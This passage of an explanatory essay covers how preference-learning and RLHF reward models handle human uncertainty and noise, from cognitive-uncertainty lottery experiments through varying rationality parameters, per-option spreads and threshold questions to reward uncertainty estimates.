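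In Enke and Graeber's main lottery experiment, 500 people stated the sure payment they considered as good as a lottery, such as a 10% chance of $20. The next screen asked how certain they were, from 0% to 100% in steps of five, that they "actually value this lottery" within 50 cents of that amount. Enke and Graeber measured cognitive uncertainty as 100% minus this answer. It was above zero for 83% of the valuations. Participants were not paid for accurate answers to the certainty question, but the answers seem to be informative. When participants valued the same lottery twice, those who reported more uncertainty tended to change their valuation more (a rank correlation of 0.27).

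For people who reported no uncertainty, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning raised the valuation by 0.73% of the prize. At 50% uncertainty, it raised the valuation by only about 0.4%, a fall of 33.5 percentage points in the slope. The regression line gives these average values for a $20 prize:

| Chance of winning $20 | No uncertainty | 50% uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.40 | $7.20 |
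| 90% | $17.10 | $13.60 |

Unsure people overvalued the poor lottery and undervalued the good one, compared with people who were sure. Enke and Graeber describe this with the same kind of weighted average as in the film example:

average answer = λ·(best answer) + (1 − λ)·(default)

Here λ falls as uncertainty rises, and the default is the answer a person would give without thinking about the problem. The estimated default was 43% of the prize in this experiment and 40% in an earlier one. In a second task, participants saw coloured balls drawn from a bag and judged the probability that the balls came from one bag rather than another. Going from no uncertainty to 50% uncertainty cut the slope by 21 percentage points, and the estimated default was 52%. Enke and Graeber's column *Cognitive uncertainty* illustrates such a default with Barack Obama's reply when intelligence officers gave him a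 30% to 95% probability that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound. Obama called it "50:50", which Enke and Graeber interpret as meaning "I don't know".

People who report doubt may differ from other people in many ways, so Enke and Graeber also created doubt experimentally. They showed some participants the chance of winning as a calculation, such as "(7×6/2 − 11)%" instead of 10%. Reported uncertainty rose by 45%, and valuations moved closer to the middle. The new format gave participants no reason to change their tastes, so this is the best evidence that difficulty itself causes the pull toward the middle. Valuations that economists would normally read as attitudes to risk therefore partly reflect difficulty. Enke and Graeber make a similar case about patience in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*. Unsure people treat different delays as partly alike, which helps explain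 why they often appear very impatient.

The experiments are less clear about why answers move to the middle. A person might shift every answer toward a default, or might sometimes think the problem through and otherwise pick at random. Both produce the same average, and Enke and Graeber accept both explanations. The difference is large for pairwise comparisons, because random picking only shrinks a reward gap, while leaning on a default can reverse its sign.

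One way to decide between them is to move the default and see whether unsure people's answers move with it. Enke and Graeber (2019), an earlier version of the study, reports tests that did this and presents the results as causal evidence for the role of cognitive uncertainty. The published article makes a weaker claim. Its experiments raised the number of possible outcomes from two to ten without changing the correct answer, which should in theory lower the default from one half toward one tenth. The results were mixed. The pull toward the middle is well established for these tasks, but it is not well established that a stable prior guess causes it. All the tasks asked for a number on a scale with a visible middle, so they resemble ratings more than a choice between two texts.

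### A respondent who is still learning

Respondents with little experience may gain more while the system is watching them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. A learner chooses repeatedly and sees the reward of each choice, while a predictor sees only the choices and tries to work out the rewards. One of their examples is a service that recommends films to someone who explores several genres before settling on thrillers.

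A perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the rewards already. Although their choices are noisy, the probability of each choice depends on the true utilities. The Boltzmann rule therefore poorly describes someone with little experience of the options, such as a person who has seen only one documentary. It doesn't describe exploration either, because a Boltzmann-rational person keeps trying inferior options at the same rate however much they have learned.

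The first alternative in the paper assumes only that the person learns to choose well. Regret is the total reward that the best single option would have given, minus the total that the learner got. A no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks to zero over time. A predictor can learn which option is best from such a person by assuming that their latest choice was the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the predictor's regret is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's regret.

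Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the most one can hope to learn from a no-regret learner is the optimal action. Take a viewer who picks thrillers every time. This viewer has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, and also none if all genres are equally good. The choices are identical in both cases, so any method of prediction must be wrong by a fixed amount per choice in at least one of them. A system that has to choose among the other genres, say because no thrillers are available, gets no guidance from these choices.

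Recovering the rewards themselves takes stronger assumptions. In the second alternative, the learner applies the Boltzmann rule to their current estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true values. The predictor counts how often the learner chooses each option, then estimates the rewards by taking the logarithms of these frequencies and dividing by β. The paper proves that, once the learner has tried every option, the predictor's average error per choice goes to zero if no option's share of the choices vanishes. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of the number of choices, the predictor's total error grows only slightly faster.

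For example, suppose β is 1 and one genre is better than another by 1. The viewer picks the better genre in 30% of the first 100 choices and in 73% of later choices, the rate the Boltzmann rule implies. As the early choices become a smaller share of the total, the gap estimated from the overall frequencies slowly approaches 1. It is 0.06 after 200 choices, 0.81 after 1,100, and 0.98 after 10,100.

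The theorem also assumes that the predictor knows β and the sum of all the rewards. It assumes that the learner sees the rewards too, which is a more serious restriction for comparison surveys. Someone who compares two pieces of boiler advice usually never finds out whether the heat exchanger had cracked, so they have nothing to learn from. The film viewers can also violate the assumptions. If those who disliked their one documentary never watch another, they lose 1 unit of utility at every choice, and their average regret does not shrink.

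Such a habit biases beliefs downward. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that, for a broad class of learning rules, people who take more samples of things they already think well of end up with beliefs that are too low on average. Suppose every film in a genre is worth +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the genre is worth 0. Viewers who start with a −1 stop there and believe −1. Those who start with a +1 watch one more film and take the average of the two, which is 0.5 on average. The mean belief across all viewers is then −0.25. A Bayesian learner's beliefs are not biased on average, but the reversal in the film example can still occur, because an average over all genres can be right while the estimates for unusually good unfamiliar genres are too low.

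### Separating a guess from a taste for the familiar

Someone who truly valued documentaries at 0.5 and thrillers at 0.8, and whose impressions had variances of 0.19 and 0.16, would choose between them exactly as the film respondents do. An analyst could not tell the two cases apart from answers to this one question, however many were collected. Economists have long known of this problem. Tsakas (2025) notes in *Belief identification by proxy* that ordinary choices do not identify a person's beliefs unless the analyst assumes that the value of an outcome is the same in every state of the world. A homeowner might accept a bet that pays $100 if her heat exchanger is cracked because she thinks a crack is likely, or because $100 would be worth more to her with a repair bill due.

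Changing how much people know can help separate a guess from a preference. Lu (2019) proves in *Bayesian Identification* that an analyst can recover both beliefs and utilities from people's choices under two levels of information, if one is strictly more informative than the other. For the film service, this would mean asking again after the respondents have seen a dozen documentaries. People who were relying on a guess should switch, while those who prefer thrillers should choose them more consistently.

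The switch could also occur because some people value familiarity itself. They enjoy a genre more once they know its conventions, which they could learn by watching a dozen documentaries. Comparing two poor genres can distinguish this explanation from the use of a prior. Suppose a genre seen once is truly worth −2, and one seen a dozen times is worth −1. A prior guess of 0 now favors the less familiar genre by raising its estimated value, just as doubt raised the valuations of poor lotteries. A taste for familiarity still makes people less likely to choose it. The table gives the share who would choose the less familiar genre. The second and third kinds of respondent compare signals without a prior, and their tastes are set to match the first column.

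| Respondent | Documentary or thriller | The same, after a dozen documentaries | Two poor genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans on a prior guess | 31% | 92% | 69% |
| Values familiarity itself | 31% | 92% | 5% |
| Likes thrillers better | 31% | 10% | 29% |

To run the last test, an experimenter must know which genres are poor for the respondents, perhaps from similar people who have seen plenty of both kinds. The respondents must also have the same prior guess for poor genres as for good ones. If a title or review has already lowered their expectations, the prior guess pulls their answers toward a lower number and the flip may disappear.

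Tsakas instead proposes asking about a proxy, a further fact in which the person has no stake once the original question is settled. For the homeowner, it could be the result of a smoke test, since she cares about the crack and not the test. Her choices can then reveal how likely she thinks a positive test would be with a crack and without one, and Tsakas shows that these conditional beliefs are enough to recover her belief about the crack. It is harder to think of a good proxy for how much someone would enjoy documentaries. Asking again after more experience is simpler, but it requires a record of what each respondent knew when giving each answer, which a data set with one click per pair lacks.

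## Letting the noise level vary by person and by question

The film respondents knew thrillers far better than documentaries, but the Bradley-Terry model treats all their answers as equally noisy. The smallest repair keeps the fixed utilities and lets β differ between answers:

P(A over B) = σ( β · (u(A) − u(B)) )

Here β can depend on the respondent, the question or both. For the boiler question, a heating engineer would have a high β and a layperson a low one.

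Letting the noise level vary can correct one of the errors described earlier. When 400 diners who can't read the menu split evenly, the plain model gives an interval of −0.2 to 0.2 for the utility difference. If the analyst knows that the diners' β is 0.1, the standard error is ten times larger and the interval widens to about −2 to 2. But the analyst can't estimate β from an even split, so they need another source for it.

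### What comparisons reveal about β

Answers determine only the product of β and the utilities, so a utility difference of 2 with β = 0.5 looks the same as a difference of 1 with β = 1. In both cases, respondents choose the better option 73% of the time.

If β varies only by person, we can still estimate the ratio of two people's βs from their comparisons. Suppose an engineer chooses A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, while a layperson does so 62% and 56% of the time. The engineer's log-odds are about 2 and 1, and the layperson's are about 0.5 and 0.25, so the engineer's β is about four times the layperson's, whatever the unit of utility. We can test the model by checking whether the ratio of their log-odds is the same for every pair of options.

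Only the overall scale remains undetermined. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fixes it by giving the rewards a mean of zero and a root mean square of one, which is only a choice of unit. If β can be negative, reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) calls this a global sign-reversal ambiguity. Resolving it requires a further assumption, such as that most respondents tend to choose the better option.

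The problem is worse when β varies by question. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt its own noise scale, 1/β, and notes that answers identify only the reward gap divided by that scale. Respondents never compare a response about boilers with one about soup, so no comparison puts the two prompts' rewards in the same units. A fitted gap of 1 could be correct for soup and half the true gap for boilers. If training then multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(2g), where g is the fitted gap, the better boiler response goes from 50% to 88% instead of the 98% that the true gap would give.

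Calibration data can determine the scale if the analyst already knows the utility difference between the options in some questions. If the difference is 2 and respondents choose the better option 73% of the time, their β is about 0.5. Shejole and colleagues report that many crowdsourcing platforms test workers on gold-standard questions, which have known answers. But a gold-standard answer usually identifies only the better option. These tests therefore give an error rate, which the analyst can't convert to β without knowing how much better that option is.

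### One β for each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether calibrating β improves reward inference. In their 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, the reward depends on the colours a traveller lands on. A simulated person gave demonstrations, compared routes or stopped a robot. For each kind of feedback, the researchers fitted β to 20 responses, five under each of four known reward functions, and then used it to infer an unknown reward from five new responses. The fitted β worked almost as well as the true one, and much better than the usual default of β = 1 when the simulated person was very noisy.

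Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a system knows that A and B differ by 1 and must learn which is better. It starts at even odds, and each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen option by exp(β). A is better, but an unreliable respondent gives three answers for B and two for A. If the system assumes β = 5, it trusts these mistakes too much and becomes 99% sure of B. At β = 0.5 it is 62% sure of B, and at β = 0.1 only 52%. If a reliable respondent instead gives all five answers for A, a system that assumes β = 0.1 still favours A, but it is too hesitant, at only 62%.

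Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any assumed β. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise erring toward a low β.

The advice depends on their set-up, where all reward functions have the same overall size. If the rewards could grow or shrink freely, a wrong β shared by all answers would only rescale them. The advice also concerns choosing a route rather than estimating reward values. In the same experiments, underestimating β barely affected the quality of the chosen routes but increased the error in the reward values.

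The evidence from real people is limited, as the user study had only seven participants. They were given slippery controls to make demonstrations hard. Fitting β helped with demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. During calibration, people are also told what each colour is worth and asked to act accordingly, so their errors come from slips or bad planning rather than uncertainty about what they value. A β measured this way would probably be too high for a question like the boiler one, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

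### What the respondent can judge

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on both the teacher and the pair of options. They created four synthetic teachers to compare the behaviour of simulated bodies, each teacher being most reliable in a different region of the task. With a standard RLHF algorithm, a walking figure earned an average final reward of 259 when the algorithm picked teachers at random and 890 when it always queried the teacher with the highest β. On a pole-balancing task, the reward rose from 396 to 756, but this gain is much less certain because there were only five runs and the standard deviations were above 330.

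In these experiments, the algorithm received the β values directly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this would be impossible with real people, so the results show how much knowing β could help. Choosing the best teacher also doesn't help with questions outside all four teachers' expertise, where they all have a low β.

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, apply a similar idea to reward models that overweight length or agreement with the user and underweight factual correctness. They adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's answer can be expected to match their true preferences, given what they can judge. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

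Why would changing β change the balance between two qualities? Suppose correctness is worth 2 and a pleasant tone 1.5. Half the pairs differ only in correctness and half only in tone, and half of each kind involve facts that are hard to check. On those hard questions, respondents notice only a quarter of the difference in correctness but still notice tone perfectly well. Fitting the model to a large number of answers gives these values:

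| Quality | True value | Same β for all questions | β = 0.25 on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Tone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

With a single β, the fitted reward gives tone more weight than correctness. Lowering β on the hard questions restores the right order but inflates the value of tone. The lower β implies that respondents judge every aspect of a hard question poorly, including tone, so the model can fit their consistent preference for a pleasant tone only by giving tone a very high value. A low β weakens the influence of any one answer, but it makes a given choice frequency imply a larger utility difference.

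### Slips on obvious questions

The Boltzmann model predicts that even someone with a low β will almost never make a mistake when the difference is large enough. But real people sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano et al. (2017) allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The table shows how often the respondent chooses the better option under that assumption and under a lower β.

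| Utility difference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 92% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 95% |

A constant error rate limits how much an accidental click can distort the fitted rewards. Suppose the fitted reward gap is 10 and someone chooses the worse option. Under the plain model, the log loss is about 10 and the gradient shrinking the gap is close to its maximum. If the model assumes that 10% of answers are random, the loss is about 3 and the gradient is less than a thousandth as large.

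Answering at random 10% of the time gives the same probabilities as reporting the opposite of one's preference 5% of the time, because half the random answers match the preference. Shejole and colleagues describe an older model, Crowd-BT, that gives each worker their own reversal rate. An analyst can estimate this rate from obvious questions, where mistakes are unlikely to have another cause. Using one rate per person suits a passer-by who answers without reading. It is less suitable for a careful reader who doesn't know about boilers, since that person makes few mistakes on other subjects.

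*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and gives every comparison its own reliability weight, in a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. A weight of 1 means the answer reports the true preference, and a weight of one half makes the answer uninformative. A genuine tie corresponds to one half, but the paper notes that intermediate weights can have other causes. If each weight could be set freely, the weights could explain away any answer, so the method relies on most comparisons being reliable and discounts the minority that don't fit. This would backfire with the film respondents, because 69.5% of them wrongly chose the thriller and the method would tend to discount the others.

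### Learning rewards and reliability together

Many projects have no calibration data, so they estimate rewards and β from the same answers. Shejole and colleagues give each worker a β between −1 and 1, where 1 is an ideal annotator, 0 is someone answering at random and −1 is an adversary. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating every β, holding the other fixed each time. They report that it outperforms several baselines on real and synthetic data, even with many spammers.

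In this procedure, β measures how much a worker agrees with the other workers, because a worker gets a high β by choosing items with high rewards, and the rewards are fitted to everyone's choices. Someone who agrees with the fitted ranking on 62% of pairs whose fitted rewards differ by 1 gets a β of about 0.5. If most workers like detailed answers, a careful worker who prefers short ones could get the same β as a spammer, or even a negative β.

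Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model β as a weighted sum of the annotator's characteristics, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, and is the same for all annotators. To make the two sets of weights identifiable, Liu and colleagues fix part of the formula for β in advance. In their main application, they set the weight of one characteristic to 1, which sets the scale for the other weights. This also fixes the sign, so if that characteristic actually made people less reliable, the best fit would reverse every reward.

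The algorithm takes a small step to improve the reward weights, then a small step to improve the weights in β, and repeats. Either set is easy to fit when the other is known, but fitting both together can lead to a wrong solution. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, if the algorithm starts close enough to them. In simulations where the model was correct, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true weights about 95% of the time.

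They then used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from language models. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons. Some of the estimated weights in β were:

| Characteristic | Estimated weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Lives in the United States | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
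| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they had used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Liu and colleagues interpret a higher weight as greater rationality. But the model assumes that everyone has the same underlying reward, so a group with unusual tastes will also appear less rational. Americans may have judged more reliably, or their tastes may have been closer to the fitted reward. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the theory assumes independent observations, whereas each participant contributed 28 comparisons on average, and many involved the same responses.

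This β also stays the same from question to question, so a 60-year-old engineer has the same β for a question about a boiler as for one about a poem. The experiments with real language models also don't establish that a varying β improves the rewards. Liu and colleagues chose the best of several responses using either the estimated reward or the lower end of its confidence interval. The lower end did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, as judged by another reward model. But both methods used the same fitted rewards, so the gain came from caution about estimation error.

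### Lowering β for biased answers

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each answer. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on an early diagnosis. A formula then converts this estimate into β:

β = σ( k · (θ − D) )

In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. An answer with D = 0.2 therefore gets a β of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002, which is close to keeping some answers and deleting the rest.

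The data came from tests of cognitive bias in language models. Horter and colleagues paired a correct response with a biased one and simulated annotators who preferred the biased response three times out of four. On the larger dataset, CogBias, the original language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with β set by the judge raised it to 67.6%. When the simulated annotators preferred the biased response five times out of six, the model trained with the judge's β still answered correctly 53.5% of the time.

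Changing the fixed β or assigning β at random made almost no difference. The model predicts this, because with any positive β that doesn't depend on which option the person chose, it still rates the more popular response as better. Horter and colleagues found the same when β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke bias. On a smaller dataset with 21 test questions, this version gave 9.4% correct answers, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β and 54.6% for a β that depended on the chosen response.

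With a β of that kind, the method is better understood as weighting answers by how much the judge trusts them. It is no longer a noise model, because the probabilities of the two answers need not add up to 1. Suppose the reward gap is 2 in favour of the correct response, and β is 1 if the person chooses that response and 0 if they choose the biased one. The formula then gives the correct response a probability of 0.88 and the biased one 0.5, for a total of 1.38.

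The judge therefore supplies the information that corrects the labels. For all 21 types of bias where the judge identified the biased response more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. All the fine-tuned baselines used a fixed or random β, so the results don't show whether the method beats training directly on the judge's choices.

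A judge could help with the factual part of the boiler question. It has much less evidence about whether someone would rather look after a parent or attend music school, because the correct answer depends on that person's values. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism and defend overriding people's choices only where psychologists have established that people choose less rationally.

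### Is a fitted β close enough?

Ghosal and colleagues offer the best defence of the simpler approach. They simulated people with systematic biases and fitted an ordinary β to their behaviour. This helped when people undervalued later rewards and when they focused on the most intense moment of an experience. For demonstrations from people with both biases, normalised regret (the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that the system failed to achieve) was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of the biases. Even without a model of people's biases, a system can therefore avoid much of the harm by giving their demonstrations less weight.

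The approach failed for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Their fitted β varied greatly from one reward function to another, and when this bias was strong, no reward function explained their choices well. It also failed for people who gave later rewards very little weight. A Boltzmann model described their behaviour closely, but so many reward functions fit equally well that the system couldn't identify the right one.

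Calibration can mislead when people rely on a prior guess, as the film respondents show. With documentaries worth 2 and thrillers worth 1, only 30.5% choose the documentary, which corresponds to a β of −0.8. Other respondents might have the same experience of both genres, but with documentaries worth 1 to them and thrillers worth 2. Their average estimates would be 0.25 for documentaries and 1.6 for thrillers, and 99% would choose the thriller. Their β would be 4.5, although the utility difference is the same size and they know as much about each genre.

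If the film service calibrates on equal numbers of both groups, it finds that respondents choose the better genre 65% of the time and sets β to 0.6. It then divides the log-odds of the first group by 0.6, which gives a utility difference of −1.4. The true difference is +1, and the plain model's estimate was −0.8, so calibrating has made the error larger. Giving each group its own β would fix this, but the service would first have to know which genre each group liked better.

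## Giving each option its own spread

A value of β applies to a whole answer. It can't represent viewers who know thrillers well and documentaries badly, because both genres appear in the same question. Thurstone's general formula can, since it gives every specimen its own dispersion. Some reward models now do the same and learn two numbers for each option, a mean utility m and a *spread* s, which is the standard deviation of the utility around that mean. If the fluctuations of A and B are independent,

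P(A over B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

Suppose A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0. With spreads of 1, the denominator is 1.41 and A wins 76% of the time. With spreads of 3, the denominator is 4.24 and A wins 59% of the time. A model that fixes every spread at 1 can match the 59% only by shrinking the difference between the means to one third. It therefore represents a large but uncertain advantage as a small, steady one.

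In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained language models to output both numbers for each response. They used the training rule from the boiler example, with this formula in place of the logistic function. In a second version, the network outputs a probability for each of several fixed utility levels, so the distribution need not be a bell curve.

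Spreads alone don't explain the film respondents, whose reversal came from a prior guess.

### The scale that comparisons leave open

No number of comparisons can determine the overall scale of the means and spreads. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying all means and all spreads by the same positive constant leaves every comparison probability unchanged, because the constant cancels from the numerator and denominator. For example, means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 3 give 59%, and so do means of one third and 0 with spreads of 1. This is the same ambiguity as the one between β and the utilities, with the spread in the role of 1/β, and the constant can likewise differ from prompt to prompt.

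Comparisons provide some information about relative spreads. Suppose a weak option has mean 0 and a strong one has mean 3, both with a spread of 1. The strong one beats the weak one 98% of the time. A third option with mean 1.5 and a spread of 1 would beat the weak one 86% of the time and the strong one 14% of the time. With a spread of 3, it would beat them 68% and 32% of the time. Unusually even results against both weak and strong opponents therefore suggest a large spread.

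But using this sign takes many comparisons. Three options give three choice frequencies but leave four unknowns once we fix the zero point and the scale. We need at least four options to have as many frequencies as unknowns. When each response appears in only one comparison, the network must estimate its spread from similar responses. When Fang and colleagues trained such a network on comparisons alone, the means and spreads it learned were strongly correlated, which suggests that the spreads added little information beyond the means.

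### Two threshold questions

Their remedy is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each option separately. Does its utility reach a low threshold t₁, and does it reach a higher threshold t₂? For a chatbot's response, the questions might be whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of "yes" answers, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals those shares. The model implies that m − t₁ = s·z₁ and m − t₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

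s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  m = t₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and option A reaches them 74.8% and 50% of the time. Then z₁ is 0.667 and z₂ is 0. The spread is 2/0.667 = 3, and the mean is −1 + 3 × 0.667 = 1. The two explanations of the 59% result, which no comparison could separate, now predict different answers:

| Option A | Reaches −1 | Reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, spread 3 | 74.8% | 50% |
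| Mean one third, spread 1 | 90.9% | 25.2% |

The thresholds also put responses to different prompts on one scale, as long as respondents mean the same thing by "good" when they judge boiler advice as when they judge soup recipes.

The spacing of the thresholds affects how precisely the spread can be estimated. Fang and colleagues note that thresholds close together give nearly redundant answers, and that extreme thresholds give little information because almost every option passes or almost every option fails. With 75 answers, a share can easily be off by five percentage points. If the true 74.8% is measured five points too high or too low, the estimated spread lies between 2.4 and 3.9. With thresholds of 0.5 and 1, the same error in the first share would give an estimate anywhere from 1.7 to 12.

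An earlier paper, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), fixed the scale in another way, although it did not present its method as a solution to this problem. It used data in which annotators could call two responses tied, or one slightly or significantly better. Its model treats a utility difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Because these cut-offs are fixed, multiplying all the mean utilities and spreads by the same constant does change the predictions. In the 59% example, with independent utilities, the model predicts 9% ties if the spreads are 3 and 27% if they are 1.

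### Tests with borrowed labels

Public preference datasets rarely include answers to threshold questions, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored every response with an existing Skywork reward model or with one of two DeepSeek language models used as judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The votes came from four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair, and training used the share of votes for each response. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, for the smallest network, with about a billion parameters.

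| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Mean and spread, comparisons only | With Skywork thresholds | With DeepSeek thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6–58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7–73.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0–71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3–71.7% |

Learning spreads from comparisons alone lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets. Threshold labels usually raised accuracy above Bradley-Terry's, by a lot on MultiPref and very little on PersonalLLM. With a network eight times larger, the gain on HelpSteer2 nearly disappeared. The model without thresholds scored 88.2%, and the three with thresholds scored between 87.6% and 88.8%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the small networks with thresholds scored between 0.7 points below and 1.3 points above Bradley-Terry.

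It is unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the spread, because the networks could have improved simply by learning from a better judge. The Skywork model that supplied the labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than any of the trained networks, and the competing methods did not receive its labels. Copying the judge doesn't explain all the gains, since one network trained on HelpSteer3 with DeepSeek labels scored 83.8%, while the DeepSeek judge itself scored 81.7%. But the obvious control, a Bradley-Terry model that gets the same labels as extra training data, is missing.

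The identification proof also assumes that the votes and the threshold answers come from the same utilities, but here the votes came from annotators and the threshold answers from a scorer that gives each response a single label. These labels therefore don't show how much annotators vary on a response, and the spread fitted with them partly reflects how hard the scorer's label is to predict. In simulations where both kinds of answer came from the same utilities, the method recovered the means and the spreads. It outperformed the version without thresholds even when 40% of the threshold labels were wrong.

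The tests are less informative about unsure respondents because Fang and colleagues discarded every pair whose votes split evenly and because PersonalLLM uses ten reward models as annotators instead of people.

### Whose spread is it?

The votes on a pair in these datasets mostly come from different people, each judging it once. We can therefore tell from a large spread that the votes varied, but not whether anyone was unsure.

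Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an answer but is not an input to the model, including the annotator's identity, instructions and errors. Their main experiment used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They measured r², the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between the means. It was 0.89 when the model learned from the helpfulness answers alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness answers alone and 0.53 for both together. These figures are rough because r² depends on differences between means across prompts, which comparisons within a prompt don't determine. The spread grew when the answers were combined because the raters had two sets of instructions, and this could have happened even if every rater had been certain of every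 answer.

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair, 39% of pairs had diverging preferences: annotators disagreed about which response was better, and at least one preference was more than slight. In HelpSteer2 the figure was 24%. They read samples of these pairs and categorized the causes. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in a response played a part in only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator mistakes.

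I think this conclusion is plausible for questions about style but less secure for questions of fact. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Someone who can't judge the boiler advice may choose the longer response because it looks thorough, while someone equally unsure may choose the shorter one because it looks confident. A reader of the two responses would conclude that the annotators prefer different lengths.

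The learned spreads predict split votes, but not very well. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing would score 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so a small reward gap did not indicate a split vote. Their mean-and-spread model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version trained with the earlier rule, which learned only which response won, scored 0.55 and 0.57 and predicted the winner much less accurately.

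Threshold questions don't distinguish a respondent's uncertainty from disagreement between respondents either. If each person answers once, option A reaches the first threshold 74.8% of the time and the second 50% of the time, whether its utility varies within each person or only between people.

The spread can also leave out personal doubt entirely, because it reflects only doubt that makes answers vary. A respondent might think the advice to repair the boiler is worth 3 if the heat exchanger is sound and −3 if it has cracked, and consider the two equally likely. Her own distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. But if she answers the threshold questions by her mean, she will always say that the advice reaches −1 and does not reach 1. A hundred people like her would produce shares of 100% and 0%, and the formula would give a spread of zero.

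Even the estimated mean can be wrong, because votes don't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a nuisance and 10 to the other 20%. Its average worth is 1.2, but only 20% of users vote for it, so a model with normal distributions gives it a lower mean than leaving it out. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many there are. The same error can occur with a single person, if an option will probably be slightly disappointing but might turn out extremely well, and the person answers according to the more likely outcome.

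### What the model itself doesn't know

A third kind of uncertainty concerns the fitted numbers. Suppose A wins 59% of comparisons and we know that both spreads are 3. With 400 answers, the 95% interval for the difference between the means is about 1 unit wide. With 40,000 answers, it is about 0.1 wide, but the spreads are still 3. The interval reflects the statistician's limited data, and Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their spreads are not meant to represent this uncertainty.

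*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods for estimating this statistical uncertainty. One trains several small networks on top of the same language model, each from a different random starting point, and uses the standard deviation of their rewards. The networks should disagree where the data leave the reward uncertain. Another assumes a normal prior for the weights of the final layer and calculates how much the data narrow it. None of the four was consistently best. The two methods that leave the underlying language model unchanged did much better when that model had already been trained to predict rewards.

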